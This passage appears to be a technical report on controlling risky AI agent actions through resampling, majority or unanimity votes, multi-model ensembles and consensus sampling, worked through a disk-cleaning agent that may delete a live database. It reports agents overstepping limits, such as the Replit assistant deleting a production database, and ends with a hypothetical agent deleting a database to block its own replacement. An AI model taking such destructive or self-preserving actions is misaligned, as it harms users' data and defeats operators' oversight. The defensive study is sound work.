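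The majority formula needs the probability of an unsafe action in each scenario, but studies usually report an average over many scenarios. In *History Anchors* (2026), models chose one of four actions in each of 100 scenarios, after a history that contained three harmful steps. With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 76%. If Gemini had a 76% chance of choosing an unsafe action in every scenario, a majority vote of five samples would raise its rate to 91%. If it always chose an unsafe action in 76 scenarios and never in the other 24, voting would leave the rate at 76%.

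Some models make the same decision every time. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had to approve or remove something under a set of rules in 100 cases, each repeated 1,000 times. At a temperature of 0.1, it approved 84 of the cases every time and removed the other 16 every time. Its reasoning was unstable in half of the cases, but its decisions never changed, so neither a vote nor a unanimity rule could have corrected a wrong one.

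An operator can run the missing test with fairly little compute. The code draws requests before executing any, so the operator can save a context in which an agent once did harm and draw 20 requests from it without executing them. The operator can then pick random groups of five from the 20, as Mehta did with complete runs, to estimate what a majority or unanimity rule would do in that context. The operator should repeat this in several such contexts, because one can't represent the others.

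### When two requests are the same

Both rules need a way to decide whether two requests match, and exact matching often fails for agents. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) reports that five samples of a Bash command (an instruction typed into a computer's command line) produced no majority action 86% of the time. The paper's method scores candidates by the probabilities the model gave them instead of counting matches. This resolves the ties, but a harmful command to which the model assigns a high probability would also score well.

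Voting can be dangerous if the code fails to match equivalent safe requests. Suppose p is 30%, every harmful draw is the same deletion, and the safe draws are all worded differently. Two harmful draws out of five are then enough to win, so the harm rate is at least 47%, compared with 16% if the code matches the safe requests. If p is 1%, the harm rate is about 0.1% instead of 0.001%. Under the unanimity rule, the same mistake only causes extra abstentions.

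When the vote must be unanimous, matching too loosely is the greater danger. If the code compares only tool names, a request to delete the cache and a request to delete the database both count as votes for "delete directory". Five of these votes would look unanimous, and the code might run the request to delete the database.

A language model can also judge whether requests match. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that decides whether one statement follows from another. Two actions get a distance of 0 if each follows from the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Two calls to the same tool should get 0 if their arguments are equivalent and 1 if their arguments lead to different outcomes. The scale is meant to measure how consistently an agent behaves. An operator who uses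 it to approve dangerous actions should treat 0.5 as a disagreement.

For file deletions, comparing the effects of requests is probably safer than comparing their text. The code can list the files each request would delete and count two requests as the same only if their lists match. This would group a request to delete the cache directory with a request to delete every file in it. It would also catch a harmless-looking path that links to the database.

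### Choosing a rule and paying for abstention

A majority vote suits actions that are easy to undo, in contexts where repeated runs have shown that p is well below one half. For an irreversible action such as deleting a database, requiring unanimity is better because it can't make the harm more likely, even if the operator has misjudged p. Not every action needs a vote. The disk-space agent's code could run a request to list files on the first draw, and ask for four more draws only when a request would delete something.

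The operator also has to decide what happens after a tie or a disagreement. *Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration with Tool Use for Online Planning* (2024) describes an agent that answers questions about tables and votes on each next action. If several actions tie for the most votes, it takes the one it sampled first. That is sensible for a question-answering agent, but it would settle a tie over a deletion more or less by chance. For a dangerous action, the code should fall back on a safe default, such as leaving both directories alone and alerting the engineer. If the operator already has a reliable rule for recognising safe requests, the code can run a safe request whenever one appears in any draw. This is best-of-n with a fixed rule as the scorer, and it avoids most of the abstentions.

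Abstaining also has drawbacks. With single draws, agent A would delete the database in about 100 of 10,000 tasks. Requiring five draws to agree would prevent practically all of these deletions but pass about 490 tasks to a person, and in about 390 of those the first draw was safe. Stopping may also do harm, for example if the disk fills up overnight and the server stops taking orders. Mehta adds that abstentions may fall mostly on unusual requests or on users who write in less common languages, so an operator should check who is left without an answer.

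It is tempting to save the abandoned tasks by trying again, but this defeats the rule. With a p of 70%, unanimity of five leads to harm 17% of the time and abstention 83% of the time. If the code responds to every disagreement by drawing another five requests, and continues until all five agree, the harm rate becomes

p⁵ / (p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵) ≈ 99%.

This is Meyerson and colleagues' formula with k = 5, and it again has a turning point at one half. So when samples disagree, the attempt has to end, or the agent at least has to get new information before it samples again.

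## Combining different models

Resampling leaves agent B's harm at 1%, but adding a second model can reduce it. An ensemble removes more harm when its models rarely fail in the same contexts, but the available evidence suggests that language models from different companies share many of their errors.

### What a second model adds

Suppose agent B's bad servers are the ones with the out-of-date note. The operator adds a second model that also fails on 1% of servers, and runs a deletion only if both models output it. If the second model fails on different servers, perhaps ones where the database directory has a confusing name, no harmful deletion runs. The harm rate drops to zero, and the agent abstains on the 2% of servers where one of the models fails. But if the same note causes both models to fail, their outputs always match and the harm rate stays at 1%.

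The two-run test from earlier extends to this case. In a context where one model's harm rate is p and the other's is q, both draw the harmful action with probability p × q. Over many contexts, the rate at which both fail is

mean of (p × q) = (mean of p) × (mean of q) + covariance of p and q,

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. For two runs of one model, q equals p and the covariance is the variance of p, which can't be negative. For two different models it can be much smaller, or even negative if each tends to be safe where the other fails.

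With three models, the operator can take a majority vote. If each model fails independently in 1% of contexts, the harm rate is 0.03%. If half of each model's failures occur in the same contexts as the others', the rate is about 0.5%. The table, which is the author's own arithmetic, assumes that a model always fails in its bad contexts and that failing models all request the same deletion.

| Share of each model's failures common to all three | Harm, majority vote | Harm, unanimity | Abstentions under unanimity |
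|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0 |

Even a 5% overlap more than doubles the harm from a majority vote. At 50% overlap, nearly all the remaining harm comes from the shared contexts, so requiring unanimity hardly reduces harm further than a majority vote does.

### Independently written programs that failed together

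Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention two systems that instead require two programs to agree and default to a safe state if they don't. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps, and on Swedish railways it turned the signals red.

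The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. To test it, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Any difference from a trusted reference program counted as a failure.

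The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

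Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce the faults that cause shared failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

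Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than two-thirds of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. But if the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million inputs. The shared failures must have involved many versions at a time. If only two versions had failed on each of the 429 inputs, the average trio would have failed about once, because few trios would have contained both of those versions.

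Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had read. A misleading note in a server's documentation has the same effect on an ensemble if all the models read it. An operator might therefore gain more by giving the second model different information, such as a list of the files that running programs have open, than by giving the same documentation to a model from another company.

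### How often language models share errors

In the largest measurement, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used public answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace it was 42%, compared with 13%.

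More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. For a typical pair on Helm, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company added only about 2. On HuggingFace, a shared company and a shared architecture mattered more, adding about 7 points each. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

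Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer, and the answer key can be wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of the seven had a faulty key or more than one right answer. But Bradley regards such cases as exceptional, and every pair of models in his data shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

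Kim and colleagues' measure also doesn't show how often two models fail together, because it only counts questions where both failed. When an agent chooses between two directories, only one choice is wrong, so two models that both fail always make the same request. The operator needs to know how often the second model fails in the contexts where the first one does.

Shared errors also affect best-of-n. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have given the same answers, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. A scorer from another company could approve a harmful request for the same reason.

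*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) gave 15 newer models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions and measured the majority vote directly. The vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

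The vote did beat the average model, which scored about 0.75. If 15 models with that accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors account for most of the shortfall. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, so no model could know the answer and voting couldn't help.

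Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better individual models or from giving models authoritative sources, not from consensus. Their conclusion is reasonable for votes that always produce an answer, but they didn't test abstention. All 15 models were right on 31% of the questions and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. Answering only when all 15 agreed would therefore have given wrong answers to at most 1.6% of the questions, compared with 9.5% for the best model, but would have left about two-thirds unanswered. An operator who only needs a second opinion on deletions might accept that many abstentions.

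Adding more models doesn't remove shared errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the error that remains with an unlimited number of equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions. They assume that each model has a hidden score on each question, partly its own and partly shared with the others, and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. If the models' accuracy is α and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the remaining error is

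Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are wrong 10% of the time, this is about 3.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 8.8% when ρ is 0.9. It equals the share of questions on which each model is more likely to be wrong than right, which is the same turning point as for votes within one model.

The most accurate models make the best ensemble when their errors are independent, but when models share errors, a less accurate model can be more useful if its mistakes are different. Turkmen and colleagues build an ensemble one model at a time, each time adding the model that provides the most new information about the right answer. This method beat picking the most accurate models on two sets of questions and one set of film reviews.

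### Testing a second model

An operator can measure the overlap between two models' failures with little work by saving the contexts where the first model failed and running the second model on them. If the second model fails in 50 of 100 such contexts, requiring both models to agree would remove about half of the harm. The operator should repeat the runs if the second model has an intermediate harm rate in those contexts.

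Even if the second model is safe in all 100 contexts, it could share up to about 3% of the first model's failures. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a more general version of this point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argued that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires.

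The test might also show that one model is enough. For example, GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action with the neutral prompt in *History Anchors*, so using it alone would have avoided every unsafe action, as would requiring it and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to agree. An ensemble is more useful when each model is safe in some contexts where the other fails and the operator can't tell in advance which to trust.

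### Consensus sampling

Voting requires matching requests, and models rarely write the same long program twice. Some harms, such as a well-hidden security hole in a program, are also impossible to spot by reading the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes combining models by comparing the probability each model assigns to an output, which doesn't require inspecting the output or having two models write the same one.

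The operator sets the number of models (k), how many of them to assume are safe (s), and the maximum number of rounds (R), but doesn't have to know which models are safe.

1. The code picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
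4. If it rejects the output, it starts another round. After R rejections, it abstains.

An output that one model strongly favours and the others consider very unlikely will almost always fail step 3.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. The chance of drawing a particular output in a round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Adding this up over all harmful outputs and all R rounds gives

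risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models).

Suppose the disk-space agent uses three models. Two have a 0.00001 chance of generating a request to delete the database, and the third always generates one. With s = 2 and R = 10, the chance of harm is at most 0.0001. Picking one of the three models at random would cause harm a third of the time. The next table shows one round.

| | Delete database | Delete cache |
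|---|---|---|
| Probability under each safe model | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| Probability under the harmful model | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of being drawn | 0.33334 | 0.66666 |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 0.00003 | 0.75 |
| Chance of being drawn and accepted | 0.00001 | 0.5 |

The actual chance of harm over ten rounds is about 0.00002, a fifth of the limit. But a simple majority vote with one draw from each model has about the same chance of harm and doesn't need any output probabilities. Consensus sampling therefore has little advantage over a vote for a choice between two directories. It is more useful for outputs such as programs, where exact matches are rare.

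The agent's risk depends on the choice of s. If the out-of-date note misleads two of the three models and the operator leaves s at 2, the agent deletes the database about 99.9% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but the mean risk of the two safest models is now about 50%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any level of risk. With s = 1, the risk is again at most 0.0001 and the agent almost always abstains. But any single model can also force an abstention by giving safe outputs a probability of zero.

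### When consensus sampling abstains

Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. This is the chance that a round ends in an acceptance, so the chance of abstaining is

(1 − Z)ᴿ.

In the example with one harmful model, Z is about 0.5 and the agent abstains about 0.1% of the time. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show that if two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty, but going from ten rounds to fifty also raises the limit on harm fivefold. They prove that no other method can improve on both abstention and worst-case risk at once.

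The biggest practical obstacle is that even harmless models may overlap very little. Small differences in punctuation or wording can build up over a long output until neither of two models assigns much probability to what the other writes. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the overlap was small even between models trained by the same method. The overlap shrinks further when agents reason before they act, because two models that request the same deletion will probably have written different reasoning.

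The operator also needs each model's probability for text that a different model wrote, so rented models are usable only if their providers supply those probabilities. Scoring the request without the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the request's probability is a sum over every possible line of reasoning. The operator could give all the models the same summary of the situation and ask for a one-word choice, but an error in the summary would mislead all of them.

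Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. For example, a small model that seems unlikely to hide anything could write the final output, using short hints from larger models. Another is to multiply the acceptance probability by a constant, up to a maximum of 1. This reduces abstentions but raises the limit on harm by the same factor.

Consensus sampling was tested on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B. Each of 30 prompts had two ordinary sources and a third that hid a made-up credit card number in the image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, a true failure rate of up to 12% is still compatible with this result. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely and the experiment did not test the main obstacle, which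 is too little overlap between sources.

The method offers no protection if all the models are unsafe in a context. Its guarantee covers only a single prompt, so the risk can add up over repeated calls. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. The out-of-date note is more like a jailbreak, because every model that reads it may make the same mistake.

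### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. It scores each one by adding up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models assign to that output, then returns the output with the highest score.

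The price is an extra term in the limit on harm, which becomes

R × (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is here the chance that this final step returns a harmful output. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as R grows. But if the models barely overlap, Z is close to zero and (1 − Z)ᴿ stays close to 1 for any practical R. Most outputs then come from the final step, and the proof gives no useful limit on ρ.

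The extra term can matter even when the overlap is large. In the three-model example, all ten rounds fail about 0.1% of the time. If both requests reach the last comparison, the method selects the request to delete the database, because the harmful model assigns it a probability of 1 and the safe models assign the cache request 0.99999. The extra term could therefore add almost 0.1 percentage points of harm, about ten times the original limit of 0.01%.

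The paper's simulations show the same trade-off. With safe models in the majority, the share of runs in which the final answer came from a safe model (the "safe rate") rose from 20% under the original method to 83% under the new one, and abstentions fell from 72% to zero. The remaining runs, in which an unsafe model supplied the answer, rose from about 8% to 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, these runs rose from about 16% to 32%.

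## Using the controls in a run of many steps

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, and a single harmful action can ruin it. A control that works well enough for one decision may therefore be too weak for the whole run. Earlier steps also become part of the context for later ones, so one unlucky draw can raise p for the rest of the run.

### How small rates add up

If each of n steps has the same harm rate p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is

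1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance p of a harmful action at each step is 0.01%, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is 9.5%. A majority vote of three samples at each step lowers the chance per step to about 3p², or 0.000003%, and the chance over the run to about 0.003%.

A single step where harm is likely can undo this gain. If p is 100% at one step, the run always does harm, with or without voting. If p is 60% at one step and 0.01% at the other 999, voting raises the chance of harm over the run from 64% to 65%, even though it removes nearly all the risk from the other steps.

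Suppose the disk fills up every night, and agents A, B and C each clean the same set of servers for 100 nights. The value of p on each server stays the same throughout, and each agent's average harm rate on any one night is 1%. The table shows the share of servers on which each agent deletes the database at least once during the 100 nights (calculated for this report).

| | One draw | Majority of three | Majority of five |
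|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 63% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Agent B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Agent C | 10% | 9.4% | 5.8% |

A vote of three removes 72% of agent C's harm on a single night but almost none over 100 nights, because the remaining 2.8% chance per night on the bad servers adds up to 94%. An operator should therefore start from the acceptable risk for the whole run and calculate the limit for each step from it. To keep the risk below 0.1% over 1,000 steps, p has to be below about 0.0001% at each step. Showing that directly would take about three million clean draws, so in practice the operator has to rely on a calculation that assumes independence.

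### Voting on each action or comparing whole runs

The operator can draw each action several times before executing it, or have the agent complete the whole task several times and then choose among the results. Voting on each action works much better against small independent risks. In the 1,000-step example, three complete runs take 3,000 calls, the same as three draws at every step. But each complete run has a 9.5% chance of harm, so the chance that at least two of the three do harm is 2.5%, compared with a 0.003% chance of harm over the whole run when voting at each step.

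Comparing whole runs also requires a state that the operator can reset. A coding agent can work in three copies of a repository, and the operator can keep one and discard the others. But a later run can't undo a sent email or restore a table deleted without a backup, and Hägele and colleagues noted that agents acting in the world usually face this situation. If all three runs had live tools, repeating the task would increase the risk of harm, because the chance that at least one run did something irreversible would be 26%. The operator therefore needs to cut the copies off from real email accounts, payment systems and databases.

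Whole runs do have one advantage. They start again from the beginning, before any of the agent's own mistakes have entered the context.

### How an unlucky draw becomes a reliable failure

In the earlier disk-space example, one draw in ten wrongly described the database as an old copy, which raised the chance of deletion from 1% to 80%. Suppose the agent writes that description in an early step, and it stays in the history when the agent chooses what to delete. The overall chance of harm is still 8.9%. But a vote of five on the deletion request raises it to 9.4%, because all five draws share the same description, and when that description is wrong, p is 80%, well above one half.

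Voting on the description as well would lower the harm to about 0.8%, and taking the majority of five whole runs would lower it to about 0.6%. The operator can get the same 0.6% without repeating the run by removing the description from the saved context before drawing the deletion requests. The model then interprets the directory listing afresh for each draw, so the draws no longer share one bad interpretation.

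In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's earlier errors affect its later answers. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs got longer.

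The researchers then rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. The effect probably depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which the model only had to raise by one each time, stayed accurate where the running total had not.

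Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote at every turn helped Gemma3 12B only slightly, while showing the model only its most recent turns helped much more. Voting may have worked so well for Meyerson and colleagues on the Towers of Hanoi partly because each call left out most of the history. A disk-space agent can't drop its history so easily, because it needs a record of which directories it has already checked.

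Reasoning may reduce the problem. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. It's unclear how far this applies to agents, which often have to use their earlier results. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% involved something similar, such as repeating a failed search. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct in those tasks is subjective.

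Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that a single failed tool call in the history can make the same call much more likely. With four candidate actions, the probability of the call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the call and its error message were in the history. If these figures held in every context, a majority vote over three samples would cut the 6% to 1% but raise the 54% to 56%. Most of the effect came from the wording of the call being in the context. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the calls were mistakes, not harmful actions, so the effect in a current agent could be much smaller.

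Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the attempt and starting again from the old context multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because a model that chooses deterministically makes the same choice in the same context. An operator who restarts from an earlier point therefore needs to either sample randomly or add new information to the context.

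*History Anchors* has more direct evidence on harmful actions, although it used handwritten histories and sampled only one answer per scenario. When prompted to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action in 4% of scenarios when all three earlier steps were safe and in 100% when one was unsafe. GPT-5.5 chose no unsafe actions under the neutral prompt, but under the consistency prompt it chose them in at most 3% of scenarios with one unsafe step and 76% with two. Operators should therefore be wary of prompts that tell an agent to carry on in the same way.

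Bad text in the history doesn't always raise p. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) stopped eight open-weight agents before a possible unauthorised action. They compared histories containing a jailbreak with copies in which neutral text replaced it, and counted the cases where an agent took the unauthorised action after both a neutral reminder and a safety reminder. At the earlier of two stopping points, replacing the jailbreak cut these cases from 27 to 4 out of 190 for Mistral-Small-24B but raised them from 138 to 152 for Qwen3-14B. This is only indirect evidence about an agent's own mistakes, because the jailbreak came from outside and the agents hadn't yet done anything unauthorised.

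The safety reminder didn't reliably reduce unauthorised actions either. Compared with the neutral reminder, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's from 440 to 258 out of 760, but slightly increased Qwen3-14B's, from 671 to 701.

An agent can also miss a fact at an early step and later act without it. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they change anything. For instance, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent has to look up that charge, not another one for the same amount. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to allow, block or defer them, but it completed 60.3% of the tasks where it had to investigate and then take one action itself.

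These rates don't measure harm, since an agent that refunded the right charge without checking it would also fail. But agents that had gathered the required facts usually carried out a single action correctly. If the disk-space agent never checks which directory holds the live database, all five draws of a deletion request will lack that fact. Checking it would probably help more than five more draws.

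### Measuring reliability across repeated runs

Two common measures for repeated runs are pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. If p is the chance of failing a given task on one attempt, 1 − pass@k estimates the mean of pᵏ across tasks. The two-run test uses this quantity with k = 2.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both measures for three attempts. In a group of 48 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in all three attempts on 29% of the tasks and in at least one attempt on 48%. It therefore failed all three attempts on 52% and had mixed results on 19%. In another group of 18 tasks, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in any attempt, so there was no correct attempt for even a perfect scorer to choose.

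Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a separate score for the consistency of outcomes. If p̂ is an agent's observed success rate on a task, its consistency there is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Counting a safe action as a success, and using the true rates, agent A would score 0.960, agent C 0.964 and agent B a perfect 1. The score hardly distinguishes A from C and is highest for the agent whose failures no resampling can fix.

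This follows from the aim of measuring consistency separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so that a good average can't hide a rare catastrophe. An operator needs to look at both the reliability score and safety.

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those releases, and even the newest models were only modestly consistent. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Votes on single steps will therefore include disagreements unrelated to safety, such as when an agent checks the logs first in one draw and the backups first in another.

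Average scores can hide large changes between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model, scored differently between runs. But the average change was 0.03 or less for every model because gains and losses cancelled out. Most tasks barely varied, so an operator who keeps the results for each context separately can find the few that vary more.

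### A procedure for the operator

1. Sort the agent's tools by what they can change. Lin and colleagues separate calls that gather information from "consequential actions", which change something outside the agent. The operator should then mark which consequential actions can be undone, and how. Deleting a database with a backup from last night still loses a day of records. Where possible, make the action reversible first, for example by copying the directory to another disk before deleting it.

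2. Choose a rule for each group of tools and a safe default before the run starts, and keep unanimity for actions that can't be undone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing, with more repeats where results vary or mistakes cost more.

3. When the first draw requests an irreversible action, hold the request and check that the agent has gathered the facts it needs. Then draw again from the saved context, leaving out the agent's own earlier conclusions where it can work them out again from the tool results.

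4. If the draws fail the rule, carry out the default and end the attempt instead of asking again.

5. Log every draw, including the discarded ones, along with its context. Frequent disagreements show where p is neither low nor near 1. Reliable failures produce no disagreements, so a person should also review a sample of the unanimous approvals.

6. Measure p again after any change to the model, prompt or tools, using the saved contexts. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning noticeably affected many models' performance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings by counting how many tasks move into or out of the group that the agent solves every time. An operator can do the same with contexts that used to be safe on every draw.

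Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An instruction in the prompt may lower p, but the code that runs the tools also needs a rule for handling a deletion request if the agent makes one anyway.

### What the extra calls cost

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, ten of which are deletions. At each deletion, the agent has a 1% chance of choosing the live database, and the draws are independent. The other steps can't do harm. The figures are again the author's own arithmetic.

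| Rule | Calls | Chance of harm in the run | Chance of stopping for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw at each step | 1,000 | 9.6% | 0 |
| Majority of three at every step | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Majority of three at deletions only | 1,020 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Unanimity of three at deletions only | 1,020 | 0.001% | 26% |
| Majority of three whole runs | 3,000 | 2.6% | 0 |

Voting only on the deletions gives the same protection as voting on every step, but adds 2% to the number of calls instead of 200%. Extra calls late in the run can cost more than average because the model has a longer history to read. If every step adds the same amount of text, the 20 extra calls increase the total text the model reads by about 2% when the deletions are evenly spread, and by about 4% when they all come at the end.

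Abstentions add up over a run, just as harm does. Requiring three draws to agree stops the agent at only 3% of deletions but interrupts about a quarter of the runs. If eight of the ten directories have good backups, the operator could use a majority vote for those and require unanimity only for the other two, which would reduce the share of interrupted runs to about 6%.

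## Harmful actions a model chooses reliably in certain contexts

Agent B requests deletion of the live database on every draw on its bad servers. Lowering the temperature, voting and unlimited redrawing all left its average harm rate at 1%. Only a scorer that could reject every candidate, or a second model without the same fault, reduced the rate. Any model with a p near 1 in some context has this problem. Researchers have measured rates that high in real models, and in some cases a trivial change of wording reduced the rate to zero.

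### Why extra draws run out

Suppose the operator has to run one of n independent draws, each harmful with probability p. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer leaves a harm rate of pⁿ, the chance that all n draws are harmful, and no vote or imperfect scorer can go lower. Getting this rate under 1% takes 44 draws when p is 90%, 459 when p is 99%, and about 4,600 when p is 99.9%.

Redrawing can still work when p is high but below 1, but only with an extremely good scorer. Suppose p is 96%, the scorer wrongly rejects 5% of safe requests, and the operator redraws until one passes. To keep the harm rate below 1%, the scorer can accept no more than about 1 harmful request in 2,500. When p was 1%, a scorer that accepted 1 harmful request in 10 reduced the harm rate to about 0.1%.

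Adjusting the temperature can get around the limit because it changes the distribution being sampled. As in the example with three opening lines, greedy decoding can avoid harm that is split among several lines of reasoning. It could do so even when p is 96%, if one safe opening had a probability of 4% and 48 harmful ones had 2% each. An operator can't count on this, because lowering the temperature normally makes a likely action likelier, as it did slightly for Mistral Small in the temperature sweep.

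When p is 1, every draw is the harmful action, so choosing among the draws can't prevent it. A scorer that can abstain can stop the agent, but then all the protection comes from the scorer. Requiring agreement from a second model can also stop the action if that model doesn't have the same fault. The operator can also change the context, for instance by deleting the misleading note, so that the model draws from a different distribution.

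### Accidental and deliberate harm

A harmful action is accidental if the model has misunderstood the situation, and deliberate if the model recognises the harm and chooses the action as a means to some goal. Either kind can occur randomly or reliably. The examples and figures in the table are invented.

| | Example | p | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental and random | The agent occasionally confuses two similar directory names | 2% | 0.008% |
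| Accidental and reliable | An out-of-date note describes the database as temporary | 99% | 99.999% |
| Deliberate and random | Under orders to keep the server running, the agent occasionally sacrifices the customer records knowingly | 2% | 0.008% |
| Deliberate and reliable | The agent reads that a migration will replace it, and almost always deletes the database to stop the migration | 99% | 99.999% |

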